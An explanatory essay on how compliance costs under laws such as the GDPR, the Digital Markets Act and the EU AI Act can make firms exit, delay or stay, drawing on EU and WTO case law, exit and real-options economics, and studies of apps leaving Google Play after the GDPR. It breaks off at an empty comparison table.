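# When AI Regulation Works as a De Facto Ban Through Compliance Costs

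## What a de facto ban is, and the laws involved

In the early 1970s, anyone with a certificate of origin from the British customs authorities could sell Scotch whisky in Belgium. Traders who bought their Scotch in France, where it was lawfully on sale, could get that certificate only with great difficulty, and the Belgian authorities prosecuted them when they imported a consignment without one.

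A de facto ban is a rule that formally permits a product but leads all or nearly all suppliers to stop offering it. The idea depends on the difference between a rule's literal effect and its practical effect. The literal effect is what the text requires or forbids. In the Belgian case, the text required a certificate. The practical effect is what suppliers and users do once the rule applies, including things the text never mentions. The certificate requirement came close to a prohibition for a trader buying Scotch in France, but Scotch remained available in Belgium because importers who bought directly from Britain could get the certificate much more easily.

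The phrase "de facto ban" now comes up often in arguments over AI. A legislature proposes that developers disclose their training data, pay for harm their models cause, or get consent before using personal data, and opponents reply that obeying would cost so much that the product would disappear. Compliance cost here means everything a firm spends or gives up to obey a rule: staff, audits, redesign, delay and lost revenue. The opponents are sometimes right, but a company that dislikes a rule has an obvious reason to predict the worst, and people use "ban" for very different outcomes.

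### Telling the outcomes apart

In the plainest case, market exit, a supplier withdraws a product that was already on sale, as Google and Meta did with political advertising in the EU in 2025. Non-entry leaves much less evidence, because the product never launches in that market and nobody can count the customers it would have had. Delay means the product launches late, as when Meta opened its social network Threads to Americans in July 2023 but to EU residents only that December. Geoblocking means a supplier refuses users in one territory while serving others, as several American newspapers did with European readers in 2018.

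Suppliers often keep a product available but remove part of it. In 2024, Google removed links to its Maps service from its European search results but kept offering search. Overcompliance means restricting or changing more than the rule requires, usually because the supplier can't cheaply separate the regulated part from the rest. An advertising platform that cannot reliably tell a campaign advert from a charity's appeal may refuse both.

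These categories overlap. Geoblocking is one way for a website to exit, and a delay looks exactly like non-entry until it ends. What they have in common is that none of them, at a single company, amounts to a de facto ban. For that, nearly the whole field of suppliers has to go or stay away. Anyone who wants to judge a claimed case can put four questions to it:

- How many suppliers left?
- For how long?
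- Could users still get a substitute?
- Did the rule cause the departure?

Counting suppliers helps only if we know roughly how large they are, since losing one firm with most of the market can matter more than losing twenty small ones. The length of time a product is unavailable distinguishes a five-month launch delay from a permanent withdrawal. Substitutes matter because users care more about what they can do than about whose product they use, so a close substitute from a rival may leave them hardly worse off.

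Cause is the hardest to establish. Companies often close products for lack of customers, and a new rule gives them a more respectable reason to cite. A company's stated reason is therefore evidence from an interested party. It counts for more if the same product remains available in places without the rule, or if rivals with different business models leave at the same time. On these questions, the Belgian whisky rule was a trade barrier but fell well short of a ban. It shut out one class of importer, quite clearly because of the certificate, but the same whisky stayed on sale, perhaps at a higher price.

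### How courts and trade panels have treated the idea

Judges have dealt with rules of this kind for half a century. In *Dassonville* (1974), the European Court of Justice interpreted an article of the European Economic Community's founding treaty that forbade quotas on imports between member states and "measures having equivalent effect". Belgium had set no quota, so the Court had to decide what counted as equivalent. It included all trading rules "capable of hindering, directly or indirectly, actually or potentially, intra-community trade".

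That test looks at effects, so a paperwork requirement can count as much as a limit on quantity. Because potential hindrance is enough, a trader need not prove that any importer gave up. The Court accepted that Belgium could act against fake Scotch, as the Community had no system of its own for guaranteeing origin, provided that the measures were reasonable and the means of proof were accessible to everyone. The certificate failed that condition because only direct importers could realistically obtain it. This reasoning is useful for later disputes over AI rules, which are often about whether anyone but the largest firms can produce the proof that a law demands.

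In 2009 the Court ruled on something closer to a true de facto ban. Italy let shops sell motorcycle trailers but forbade motorcyclists to tow them. The Court reasoned that buyers have practically no interest in a trailer they may not use, treated the rule as a barrier to the market, and then upheld it on grounds of road safety. So finding that a rule works like a ban does not settle whether the rule is bad. The legal scholar Zelger, reviewing the later case law, finds that this two-step approach (is there a restriction, and can the state justify it?) now predominates. *Keck*, a 1993 judgment that had exempted many rules about how shops sell goods, has lost importance.

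*Dassonville* is of limited use in legal challenges. According to the European Commission's *Guide on Articles 34-36* (2021), the treaty articles deal with measures taken by member states, cover goods, and apply only where EU legislation has not already fully harmonised the field. The laws that matter most for AI in Europe are EU-wide regulations and largely concern services, so the case offers almost no remedy against them, though its reasoning is still valuable.

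A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel dealt with a much broader case. European law in the 1990s let companies apply for approval to sell genetically modified (GM) crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would use their powers to prevent any new authorisation until the European Community had a law on labelling and tracing such products, as edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* reported. The approval procedure remained in law, but applications stopped getting through it. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO.

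The European Communities denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006, the panel found a general de facto moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, and undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products in the complaint, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade representative's record of the dispute. According to the summary in InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel called the moratorium general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because no one had formally adopted it.

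The ruling was narrow. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to delay, so it never had to decide whether scientific evidence justified it. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, written for the American Society of International Law, law professor Sungjoon Cho argued that the panel could have classed the moratorium as a food-safety measure and had avoided a burdensome task by not doing so. The panel also left open whether GM crops are safe and whether the approval law was lawful. By then the Community had approved two products and argued that the case was moot. The panel told it to put the moratorium right "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, partly because such an unclear measure could return.

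The four questions have mixed answers here. The moratorium shut out every applicant for about four years, and the panel determined why approvals had stopped. Substitutes were plentiful, since farmers could still grow and sell conventional crops. But the moratorium may not explain the absence of GM food from European shops. By the time of the ruling, the EU had decided on 10 GM applications and was reviewing more than 30 others, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. Yet Lieberman and Zito found in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still not readily available in EU countries four years after the ruling. Something else must have kept them out, such as reluctant shoppers, cautious supermarkets or the labelling rules that followed the moratorium. American industry groups had estimated the cost to US exporters at about $300 million a year, but that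 estimate assumes Europeans would otherwise have bought the crops.

The GM case also worked differently from most AI cases. Officials withheld permission, and no applicant could have obtained it by spending more on compliance. Under the laws below, the supplier usually decides whether to stay in the market.

### Three EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It binds public and private organisations of any size that handle personal data (information about an identifiable person). It covers organisations established in the EU and those abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation needs a legal ground for using the data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. It must explain what it does with the data, let people see, correct and in many cases delete their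 data, keep the data secure, and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. Text scraped from the web contains a lot of personal data, so the GDPR also covers AI developers who use it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Markets Act binds far fewer companies. It applies only to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. There were seven in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released third annual report*: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Since March 2024 gatekeepers have had to stop ranking their own services above rivals', let users move their data elsewhere and remove pre-installed apps, and get consent before combining personal data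 across services. Fines can reach 10 percent of global turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. Actual fines have been far smaller. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, well under 1 percent of either company's annual turnover.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds the companies that develop AI systems for the EU market and those that import, distribute or use them professionally there, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Its duties depend on the kind of system:

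- The Act forbids a short list of practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways.
- High-risk systems, those in uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices, carry the heaviest duties, which cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.
- Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks.
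- Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that the most advanced models bring further duties to address large-scale risks, among them cyberattacks and loss of control.

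Forbidden practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For breaches of the transparency rules and of the duties on general-purpose models, the ceiling is €15 million or 3 percent. The higher figure normally applies, but Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized firms face the lower one for a forbidden practice or a failure to mark AI output. A start-up with an annual turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for failing to mark its output, while its ceiling under the GDPR is €20 million, ten times its turnover. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a GDPR fine that large is unlikely in practice, but a cautious founder may still consider it.

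Besides imposing financial penalties, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. That last power would produce a ban in the ordinary sense, imposed by order.

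The Act's duties take effect in stages. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules after the technical standards for them were delayed. The dates below follow the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of practices |
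| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models, without Commission fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties and fine providers; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
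| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, the duties on general-purpose models have been enforceable for four months, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone. A company may already be holding back a hiring tool because it expects the high-risk duties, but any effect they have had so far comes from companies anticipating them. The early response to the rules already in force looks like ordinary compliance. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data, Anthropic planned a tool for detecting its watermarked text, and Google and Meta had said they would adopt marking tools.

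Under the transitional rules, a high-risk system already on sale when its duties take effect is exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Most existing products can therefore stay on the market unchanged. If the high-risk duties prove too expensive, makers are more likely to hold back new products or stop improving existing ones than to withdraw many from sale. Older general-purpose models have no such exemption and must comply by August 2027. Developers will probably withdraw some around then, but it will be hard to tell why, since they retire old models every year anyway.

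## Why compliance costs make firms leave, delay or stay

Economists treat retiring an old AI model or launching a new one as an ordinary business decision. A firm compares what it earns in a market with what it costs to comply with that market's rules, and leaves if the costs are higher. This comparison explains why a rule can drive out a hobbyist while Google stays, but it has to be extended to explain why firms delay, or why some follow a European rule even in countries that never adopted it.

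### The exit condition

A firm that cares only about profit keeps a product on a market as long as:

> margin > fixed compliance cost + expected liability

All three are yearly figures. The margin is the product's revenue in that market minus the costs that grow with use, such as computing power, customer support and any compliance work that increases with each extra user. Fixed compliance cost, such as documentation and legal advice, doesn't depend on the number of users. Expected liability is the probability of a fine or damages award multiplied by its size. Even a firm that does its best to comply has some expected liability, because rules are vague and people make mistakes.

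A hypothetical firm earns a margin of €40 million a year in the EU from an AI product and spends €5 million of it on fixed compliance costs. Its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, so the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models, which are capped at 3 percent of turnover, could reach €600 million. The €35 million left after compliance is about 5.8 percent of that maximum fine. If the firm's lawyers put the yearly chance of the fine above 5.8 percent, the product loses money on average and the firm should withdraw it. This threshold varies widely between firms, depending on their margins, compliance costs and turnover.

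| Product | Margin | Fixed compliance cost | Maximum fine | Yearly chance of a fine above which the firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor product of a large company | €40m | €5m | €600m | About 5.8% |
| Major product of the same company | €400m | €5m | €600m | About 66% |
| Only product of a company with €200m turnover | €40m | €5m | €15m | None: it could pay the fine every year |
| Product of a small firm | €150,000 | €300,000 | Any | Leaves even if the chance is zero |

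Small firms leave because of paperwork, so lowering the maximum fine would not keep them in the market. Only a cheaper procedure or an exemption would help. For a large company, the problem is the fine, which depends on its worldwide sales. Its margin comes from one product in one market, so it has good reason to give up minor products.

Meta has much less reason to give up Europe. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, reported in Competition Policy International's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025) that Meta gets 22 percent of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24 percent. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would therefore cost Meta about seven weeks of European revenue, which is a substantial loss but not enough to justify abandoning a fifth of its business.

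The example depends heavily on the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. By April 2022, European authorities had issued 1,054 GDPR fines worth more than €1.6 billion in total, according to a count by the law firm CMS cited in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022). The average was about €1.5 million, and a single fine of €746 million on Amazon made up nearly half of the total. If the large company expects a fine of €100 million instead of €600 million, it can tolerate a 35 percent yearly chance of a fine on its minor product. But directors don't always think in averages. A manager who would lose their job over a €600 million fine may well withdraw a product at a 2 percent risk.

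Some firms also stay without complying. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that weak enforcement makes this possible even inside the EU, and give an estimate of only 91 fines in the GDPR's first year. The small firm in the table might ignore the rule and hope that nobody notices. Counting departures therefore underestimates how many firms found the rule too expensive. The condition also assumes that a firm can pay to comply, so it does not apply to a direct order, such as the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

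### From one firm to a whole market

A de facto ban requires nearly every supplier to fail the exit condition, and this is harder than it sounds, because each departure makes staying more attractive for the rest. Imagine ten firms like the small one in the table. Each earns a margin of €150,000, none can afford €300,000 in compliance costs, and it looks as if the market will disappear. But when the first few leave, their customers move to the others. The ten firms together earn €1.5 million, which is enough to support five of them. The market therefore shrinks to four or five suppliers, and to produce a de facto ban the fixed cost would have to exceed €1.5 million, the most that a single remaining supplier could earn. (The true figure is probably higher, since a sole supplier can raise its prices.)

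Users may still lose, for example, low prices or a niche product that only one firm made. Siegmann and Anderljung note that higher barriers to entry can make profits more secure for the companies that enter. A large firm may therefore gain from a rule it complains about if the rule costs its rivals more.

Unlike fixed costs, damages grow with the number of users, so a firm that takes on a departing rival's customers also takes on their possible claims. If the average user brings in €10 a year and causes €12 a year in expected damages, every supplier loses €2 a year per user, however many rivals have left. Liability can therefore drive every supplier out of a market, which fixed costs rarely do, at least when suppliers can neither raise prices nor make the product safer.

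### Products on sale and products still on paper

The same rule can leave an existing product on the market but stop an identical new one from being built. Janßen and colleagues, who studied how the GDPR affected apps in Google's Play Store, explain why with a short model. A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the full cost of development. A new privacy rule raises that cost and lowers expected revenue, for instance because fewer users agree to targeted advertising. Once an app is on sale, the developer knows what it earns and can't recover the development money by closing it, so the decision to keep it depends only on whether its revenue covers the extra cost of complying.

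Suppose an app costs €80,000 to build and should bring in €100,000 over its life. A rule then adds €15,000 in compliance costs and reduces revenue by €10,000. If the app already exists, the developer compares €90,000 in revenue with €15,000 in costs and keeps it running. If it is still a plan, the developer compares €90,000 with €95,000 and drops it. The developer would close an existing app only if it would have earned less than €25,000 more without the rule.

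Developers may also drop existing and planned apps at different times. An existing app keeps earning until the day the rule applies, so its developer has no reason to close it early. A planned app would earn much of its revenue after that day, so its developer may drop it as soon as the law passes.

How much users lose depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. The existing apps that close are known to earn little, and few people will miss them. Developers also abandon planned apps that seem to have modest prospects, but they often guess wrong, so some of those apps would have become popular. If success were easy to predict, a rule would mostly remove products that hardly anyone wanted.

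Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer was responding to expected liability when they removed several small apps "in order to minimize the risk". Neither figure includes ideas that developers gave up before writing any code, and the survey reached only developers who were still in business.

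The model assumes that adapting an existing product is cheaper than building a new one. This is usually true of apps but may not be true of AI models. A developer who kept poor records of its training data can't easily reconstruct them, and removing a person's data from a trained model may require retraining it. A developer starting today can keep records from the beginning. Complying with a rule about training data could therefore cost more for old models than for new ones.

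### Why firms wait

In practice, a firm can usually wait and see, and waiting is often sensible, although the discussion so far has assumed that it must decide now or never. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory behind this. A firm that commits money it cannot recover gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called its option value.

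Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, gives a two-period example. In rounded figures, entering a market costs a firm €33.3 million. The firm would earn €11.1 million in the first period and, with equal probability, either €44.4 million or nothing in the second. If it enters at once, it can expect to earn 11.1 plus half of 44.4, or €33.3 million, so it breaks even on average. If it waits, it loses the first €11.1 million but pays the entry cost only if the market turns out well. Waiting gives it a 50% chance of making €11.1 million (44.4 minus 33.3) and a 50% chance of making nothing, for an average gain of about €5.6 million. So the firm should wait, even though entering at once would not lose money on average.

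This applies to sunk costs, which the firm can't get back. Pindyck distinguishes them from continuing costs, which stop when the firm shuts down. In his example, the firm would accept a continuing cost of up to €22.2 million per period, but a sunk cost of no more than €33.3 million, or €16.7 million per period. Among fixed compliance costs, an expensive assessment before launch deters more firms than a yearly supervision fee that adds up to the same amount, because a firm whose product fails can stop paying the fee.

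If the company with the €40 million product has not launched yet, uncertainty about how the regulator will interpret a new duty can make it wait. The company thinks that launching today carries a 10 percent chance of the €600 million fine, an expected cost of €60 million. The regulator has promised guidance in six months, which will remove the risk. Waiting costs the company two quarters of margin, or €20 million, so it waits. If the product earned a margin of €400 million a year, waiting would cost €200 million and the company would launch immediately. The two choices cost the same at a margin of €120 million a year.

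The company in this example wants to sell in the EU, so its delay is not a disguised refusal, and a faster regulator would get the product to users sooner. The example assumes that guidance removes all of the risk, which real guidance rarely does. If it removed only a quarter, waiting would save €15 million but cost €20 million, so the company would have to decide without the guidance whether the product was worth launching at all.

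Products already on sale are harder to pause, because customers who lose a service for six months find another one, and some never return. A firm may therefore keep such a product on the market at a small loss while it waits to learn how strict the regulator will be.

Pindyck also considers firms that learn from each other. If one firm's experience will show the others what something costs, each would prefer that another go first, and possibly none will. Regulation could produce the same deadlock. If every developer waits for a court to rule on a vague duty, no case will reach the court until someone launches a product and gets sued. Nearly all suppliers could then stay out of a market although none has decided against entering it. In most markets, though, a supplier with an unusually large margin will stop waiting and launch.

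### Free products, inseparable parts and firms that cannot pay

Under the exit condition, a maker who earns nothing from a product withdraws it as soon as compliance costs anything. A volunteer who maintains a free app has no margin to cover even €500 of legal advice. Companies that give away open-weight models often gain indirectly, for example by selling computing services to the people who run the models, and those gains count as part of the margin. The volunteer's enjoyment arguably counts too, though a threatening letter from a regulator would probably end it.

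The same arithmetic explains why firms overcomply. Say a disclosure rule applies to election adverts, which earn a platform €2 million a year. Another €4 million comes from adverts by charities and campaign groups that may count as election adverts, and sorting them would cost €8 million. The platform loses less money by refusing all €6 million worth. The charities and campaign groups then can't run their adverts there, even though the rule may not apply to them.

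A software firm's response depends largely on how late in development it can split the regulated version from the ordinary one. Siegmann and Anderljung describe Tesla reducing Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot is just as easy to confine to Europe, since it takes one line in the interface. A rule about training data may require what Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking, in which the developer collects different data and trains a separate model. A firm that can split its product cheaply gives Europeans a reduced or altered version, but otherwise it has to choose between leaving Europe and changing the product for everyone.

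Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause counts the damages only up to the value of their assets. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The exit condition therefore overstates the expected liability that a poor firm takes into account, so the firm may stay on the market when it ought to leave.

A hypothetical start-up has assets of €2 million and an AI product that earns a margin of €500,000 a year. Each year, the product has a 3 percent chance of causing €50 million of harm. A safety measure costing €50,000 would reduce that chance to 1 percent. The benefit to society would far exceed the cost, since the measure would prevent €1 million of expected harm a year.

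Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the start-up will not buy the €50,000 measure. It can lose only €2 million, so the measure would save it just €40,000 in expected payments. A rich company with the same product would find the measure worth buying, but it would still face €500,000 in expected damages on top of that cost, so it would leave the market. The start-up would therefore stay in the market without taking care or being able to compensate victims, while strict liability would drive out the company that could have done both.

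Shavell finds that a negligence rule is better at getting firms to take care. A firm that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing, so the start-up buys the €50,000 measure to avoid its entire expected payment of €60,000. The rule's weakness is that a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Both companies would stay on the market here, although the product still causes €500,000 of expected harm a year.

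Insurance doesn't solve the problem by itself, because poor firms have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have to bear. Legislators can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may also keep out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. A €50 million capital requirement, for example, would also exclude a start-up with a fairly harmless product. If insurers refuse to cover a new technology, compulsory insurance works as a ban on everyone who isn't rich enough to do without it.

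### The Brussels effect

All this may suggest that strict rules usually drive firms away. One well-known body of research holds that, in the EU at least, they mostly don't. The law professor Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave a name to what often happens instead: companies comply with a European rule and then apply it worldwide, even where no law requires it. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

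- The market is so large that access to it is worth more than the cost of adjusting.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules protect people who will not move away to avoid them, such as consumers. Investors can take their money to another country, so strict financial rules travel less well.
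- Firms find it impossible or too expensive to keep different standards in different markets.

Bradford's example of a failure fits the exit condition. An EU directive on scrap vehicles restricted toxic metals in cars and required recyclable parts. Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, adapted. American manufacturers sold virtually none there, so they had almost no European profit to protect and carried on as before.

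Siegmann and Anderljung apply the theory to AI by splitting it into two decisions. A firm first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the European version of its product elsewhere. By then it has already paid the fixed cost of European compliance, so that cost doesn't affect the second decision. That decision depends on whether selling the European version abroad would lose more money than maintaining two versions.

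A company's decision about whether to stay in the EU and its decision about whether to apply EU rules worldwide affect each other. Suppose the product with a €40 million EU margin also earns €300 million outside the EU, and leave fines aside. A European rule requires changes that would reduce the non-EU earnings by 5 percent, or €15 million, if the company made them everywhere. A separate version for Europe would cost €25 million a year, so a single worldwide version is cheaper. Staying in the EU then costs €20 million, including €5 million in fixed compliance costs. This is less than the €40 million margin, so the company complies worldwide. If its EU margin were only €15 million, it would leave. If the rule required only a label, the company would probably show the label in Europe and change nothing elsewhere.

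If a firm can't easily make a separate European version of its product, it has to comply with EU rules worldwide or leave the European market, and its choice depends on the size of its European business. Products that are hard to split therefore don't always favour the Brussels effect. Meyers gives one example of a product that is hard to split and one of a product that is easy to split. Apple is giving up its own iPhone connector worldwide because of the EU's rules on chargers, while Microsoft offered its version of Windows without a media player only in the EU, where hardly anyone chose it.

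The Competition Policy International article argues that digital firms should be even more reluctant than manufacturers to leave the European market. A carmaker can ship its unsold cars to another country, but an online service that already reaches the whole world has nobody else to sell to, so it cannot replace the European revenue it gives up. This is a good argument for a social network, which can add a user at almost no cost. It is weaker for a large AI model, because every answer uses computing power. A developer that is short of chips can recover part of the lost revenue by using the capacity it would have spent on Europeans to serve customers elsewhere.

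In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal with no special duties for general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. They put the regulatory costs at up to 17 percent of the investment in a high-risk system. They expected companies to apply European rules worldwide to some medical devices and to systems for managing workers, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and for most government uses. They also expected some suppliers to launch elsewhere first and smaller firms to face higher barriers. So although they were optimistic about the Brussels effect, they still allowed for a good deal of delay and non-entry.

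Other governments have been slow to copy the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Peru already had two AI laws on the European model. This is weak evidence about whether firms will leave the EU, because a company can follow the Act worldwide or leave the EU regardless of how many other countries adopt similar laws.

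### Predictions that evidence can test

If costs drive these decisions, the record should show certain patterns, and other patterns would point to another cause:

- **Size:** Small suppliers should leave first, and large companies should drop minor products before major ones. If a large company withdraws its main product while small rivals comply and stay, cost is probably not the reason.
- **Timing:** New launches should decline before a rule applies, and departures should bunch around the date when it does. Departures spread evenly over several years look more like ordinary turnover.
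- **Popularity:** Products launched under the rule should have more users on average than earlier ones, because the less promising projects no longer pay.
- **Length of delay:** A product held back by uncertainty should arrive soon after the regulator clears up the doubt. If it is still missing two years later, compliance itself may cost too much, or demand may never have been there.
- **Separable parts:** Firms should remove a feature where they can do so cheaply, and withdraw the whole product or change it worldwide where they can't.
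- **Wealth:** Damages rules should worry rich suppliers most and leave some poor ones in place, unless the law also requires insurance.
- **Whole markets:** Near-total departures should be rare. They should occur mainly where the product is free, where expected damages exceed what each user brings in, where compliance costs more than a sole supplier could earn, or where nobody can meet the standard at any price.

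## Statistical studies of exit after the GDPR

The GDPR is a good test of these predictions because it has applied to almost every digital business with European users since 25 May 2018, and economists have studied its effects closely. Their most dramatic result concerns Android apps.

### A million missing apps

Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Google publishes no full catalogue, so they started from an incomplete list, looked up each app on it, and added every "similar app" that Google recommended until the only additions were new releases. They then checked the list once a quarter and treated an app as gone after the last quarter in which they saw it.

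The Google Play store grew from 2.1 million apps in mid-2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017. A year later it had almost a million fewer, a fall of about 32 percent. About 100,000 apps had disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the law took effect.

Together, these apps had only about 3.3 percent of the market, which fits the prediction that a rule first removes the products with the smallest margins. Joel Waldfogel, one of the four economists, said of the exits in an interview, Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), "it's not a big deal because they don't have many users". He worries more about the apps that developers never launched.

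New apps are harder to count. The researchers found a new app only after Google recommended it, and they caught 44 percent of apps in the quarter of their release. The most recent quarters therefore always appear to have fewer new apps, regardless of the law. To correct for this, the researchers compared each quarter's new apps at the same age. On that basis, the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent after the GDPR took effect.

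Their survey of German developers can't confirm that the GDPR removed a third of the apps in the store. Its best-known figure is the one in seven developers who removed an app, but they did so "temporarily", according to the paper's appendix. Taking an app down for two weeks to rewrite its privacy policy is closer to compliance than to exit. Only 6.5 percent of developers deleted an app completely, though the true rate may be higher because the survey missed developers who had quit.

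### From missing apps to lost welfare

The paper's largest claim is that the GDPR will eventually reduce app users' consumer surplus, meaning what the apps are worth to them minus what they pay, by about a third. Janßen and colleagues estimated this with a model of how people choose apps, because it can't be observed directly.

In the model, every Android user picks one new app or none each quarter. The researchers infer how much people value an app from its popularity, which they measure by the number of new user ratings because they had no exact download figures. A parameter, σ, measures how easily one app replaces another. When σ is 0, another app is no closer a substitute for a given app than having no new app. When σ is 1, all apps are perfect substitutes, so users could lose half of them without minding.

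The researchers estimated σ at 0.361. They then took the apps on offer in the second quarter of 2017, deleted 47.2 percent of them at random, and calculated how much surplus was left. Averaged over 500 random deletions, the loss was 32 percent. A rough version of the calculation fits on one line:

> share of surplus remaining ≈ (share of apps remaining)^(1 − σ)

With 52.8 percent of apps remaining, this gives 0.528 to the power of 0.639, or about 0.66, so users lose roughly a third. The loss is smaller than the 47 percent drop in apps because people who miss out on one app can partly replace it with another. The result depends heavily on the estimate of σ. If σ were 0.75, the loss in the full model would be only about 13 percent.

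Deleting apps at random is a strong assumption, because it implies that developers have no idea which apps will succeed. Suppose they are planning 100 apps, five of which will become hits, and a new rule stops 47 of the 100. The rule would stop two or three of the hits on average if the 47 were chosen at random, but none if developers could foresee the hits.

Janßen and colleagues tested whether developers had dropped only the failures by comparing the number of new apps with how much people used them. If they had, usage would have fallen much less than the number of apps. Instead, the new apps' share of all usage fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as their number. The researchers concluded that an app's success was nearly unpredictable, and based their main estimate on deleting apps at random.

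The study's other measures suggest that developers can predict an app's success slightly. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40 percent. The model reproduces these figures if the correlation between an app's predicted and actual quality is 0.12, which is only slightly better than guessing. Adding this foresight to the model reduces the estimated loss of surplus from 32 to 17.5 percent, presumably because a few very popular apps account for so much of the total and developers still release more of them. The higher estimate fits the usage data better and the lower one fits the counts of successful apps, so it seems fairer to quote both.

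The loss is a forecast. Users would feel it in full only once every app on sale came from the smaller generations launched after the GDPR, and by then much else would have changed. The evidence only weakly supports the prediction that apps launched under the GDPR would be more popular on average. Usage per new app rose, but so did the number of Android users. The average new app's market share rose by only about 4 percent.

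The 32 percent also leaves out any benefit from better privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate the loss at $28.74 per user per year, though they have little confidence in the model's dollar amounts. They put the gain from less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023) describes a survey with a much higher value, in which Polish students said they would pay an average of €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, for four rights under the GDPR. That figure covers the students' data everywhere, not only in apps, and people often say they would pay more for privacy than they do in practice.

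### Did Google remove the apps?

The paper appeared in May 2022. The same month, two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), objected in *Response* that Google itself had deleted most of the missing apps. Google had never thoroughly cleaned out the Play Store in its ten years, and it was full of abandoned apps and copies of popular ones.

Kollnig and Binns's best evidence is the timing. Daily counts from AppBrain, a firm that tracks the store, show that 116,654 apps vanished on 29 March 2018 (they write 2019, evidently a slip), eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Another half a million had gone by the end of April. The count then held steady until 19 May and fell by a further 750,000 by October.

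Nearly half of the decline came before the law took effect, although Janßen and colleagues' theory predicts that existing apps leave when a law starts to apply, not before. The developers of more than 100,000 apps are also unlikely to have all independently given up on the same day. A platform deleting apps in bulk or a tracking firm correcting its list would produce such a drop. Quarterly data can't show the timing of these losses, because April and June fall in the same quarter.

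Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, so they pointed to several patterns that suggest the law caused the exits. A clean-up by Google would explain most of these patterns equally well.

| Pattern | If the GDPR was the cause | If Google was the cause |
|---|---|---|
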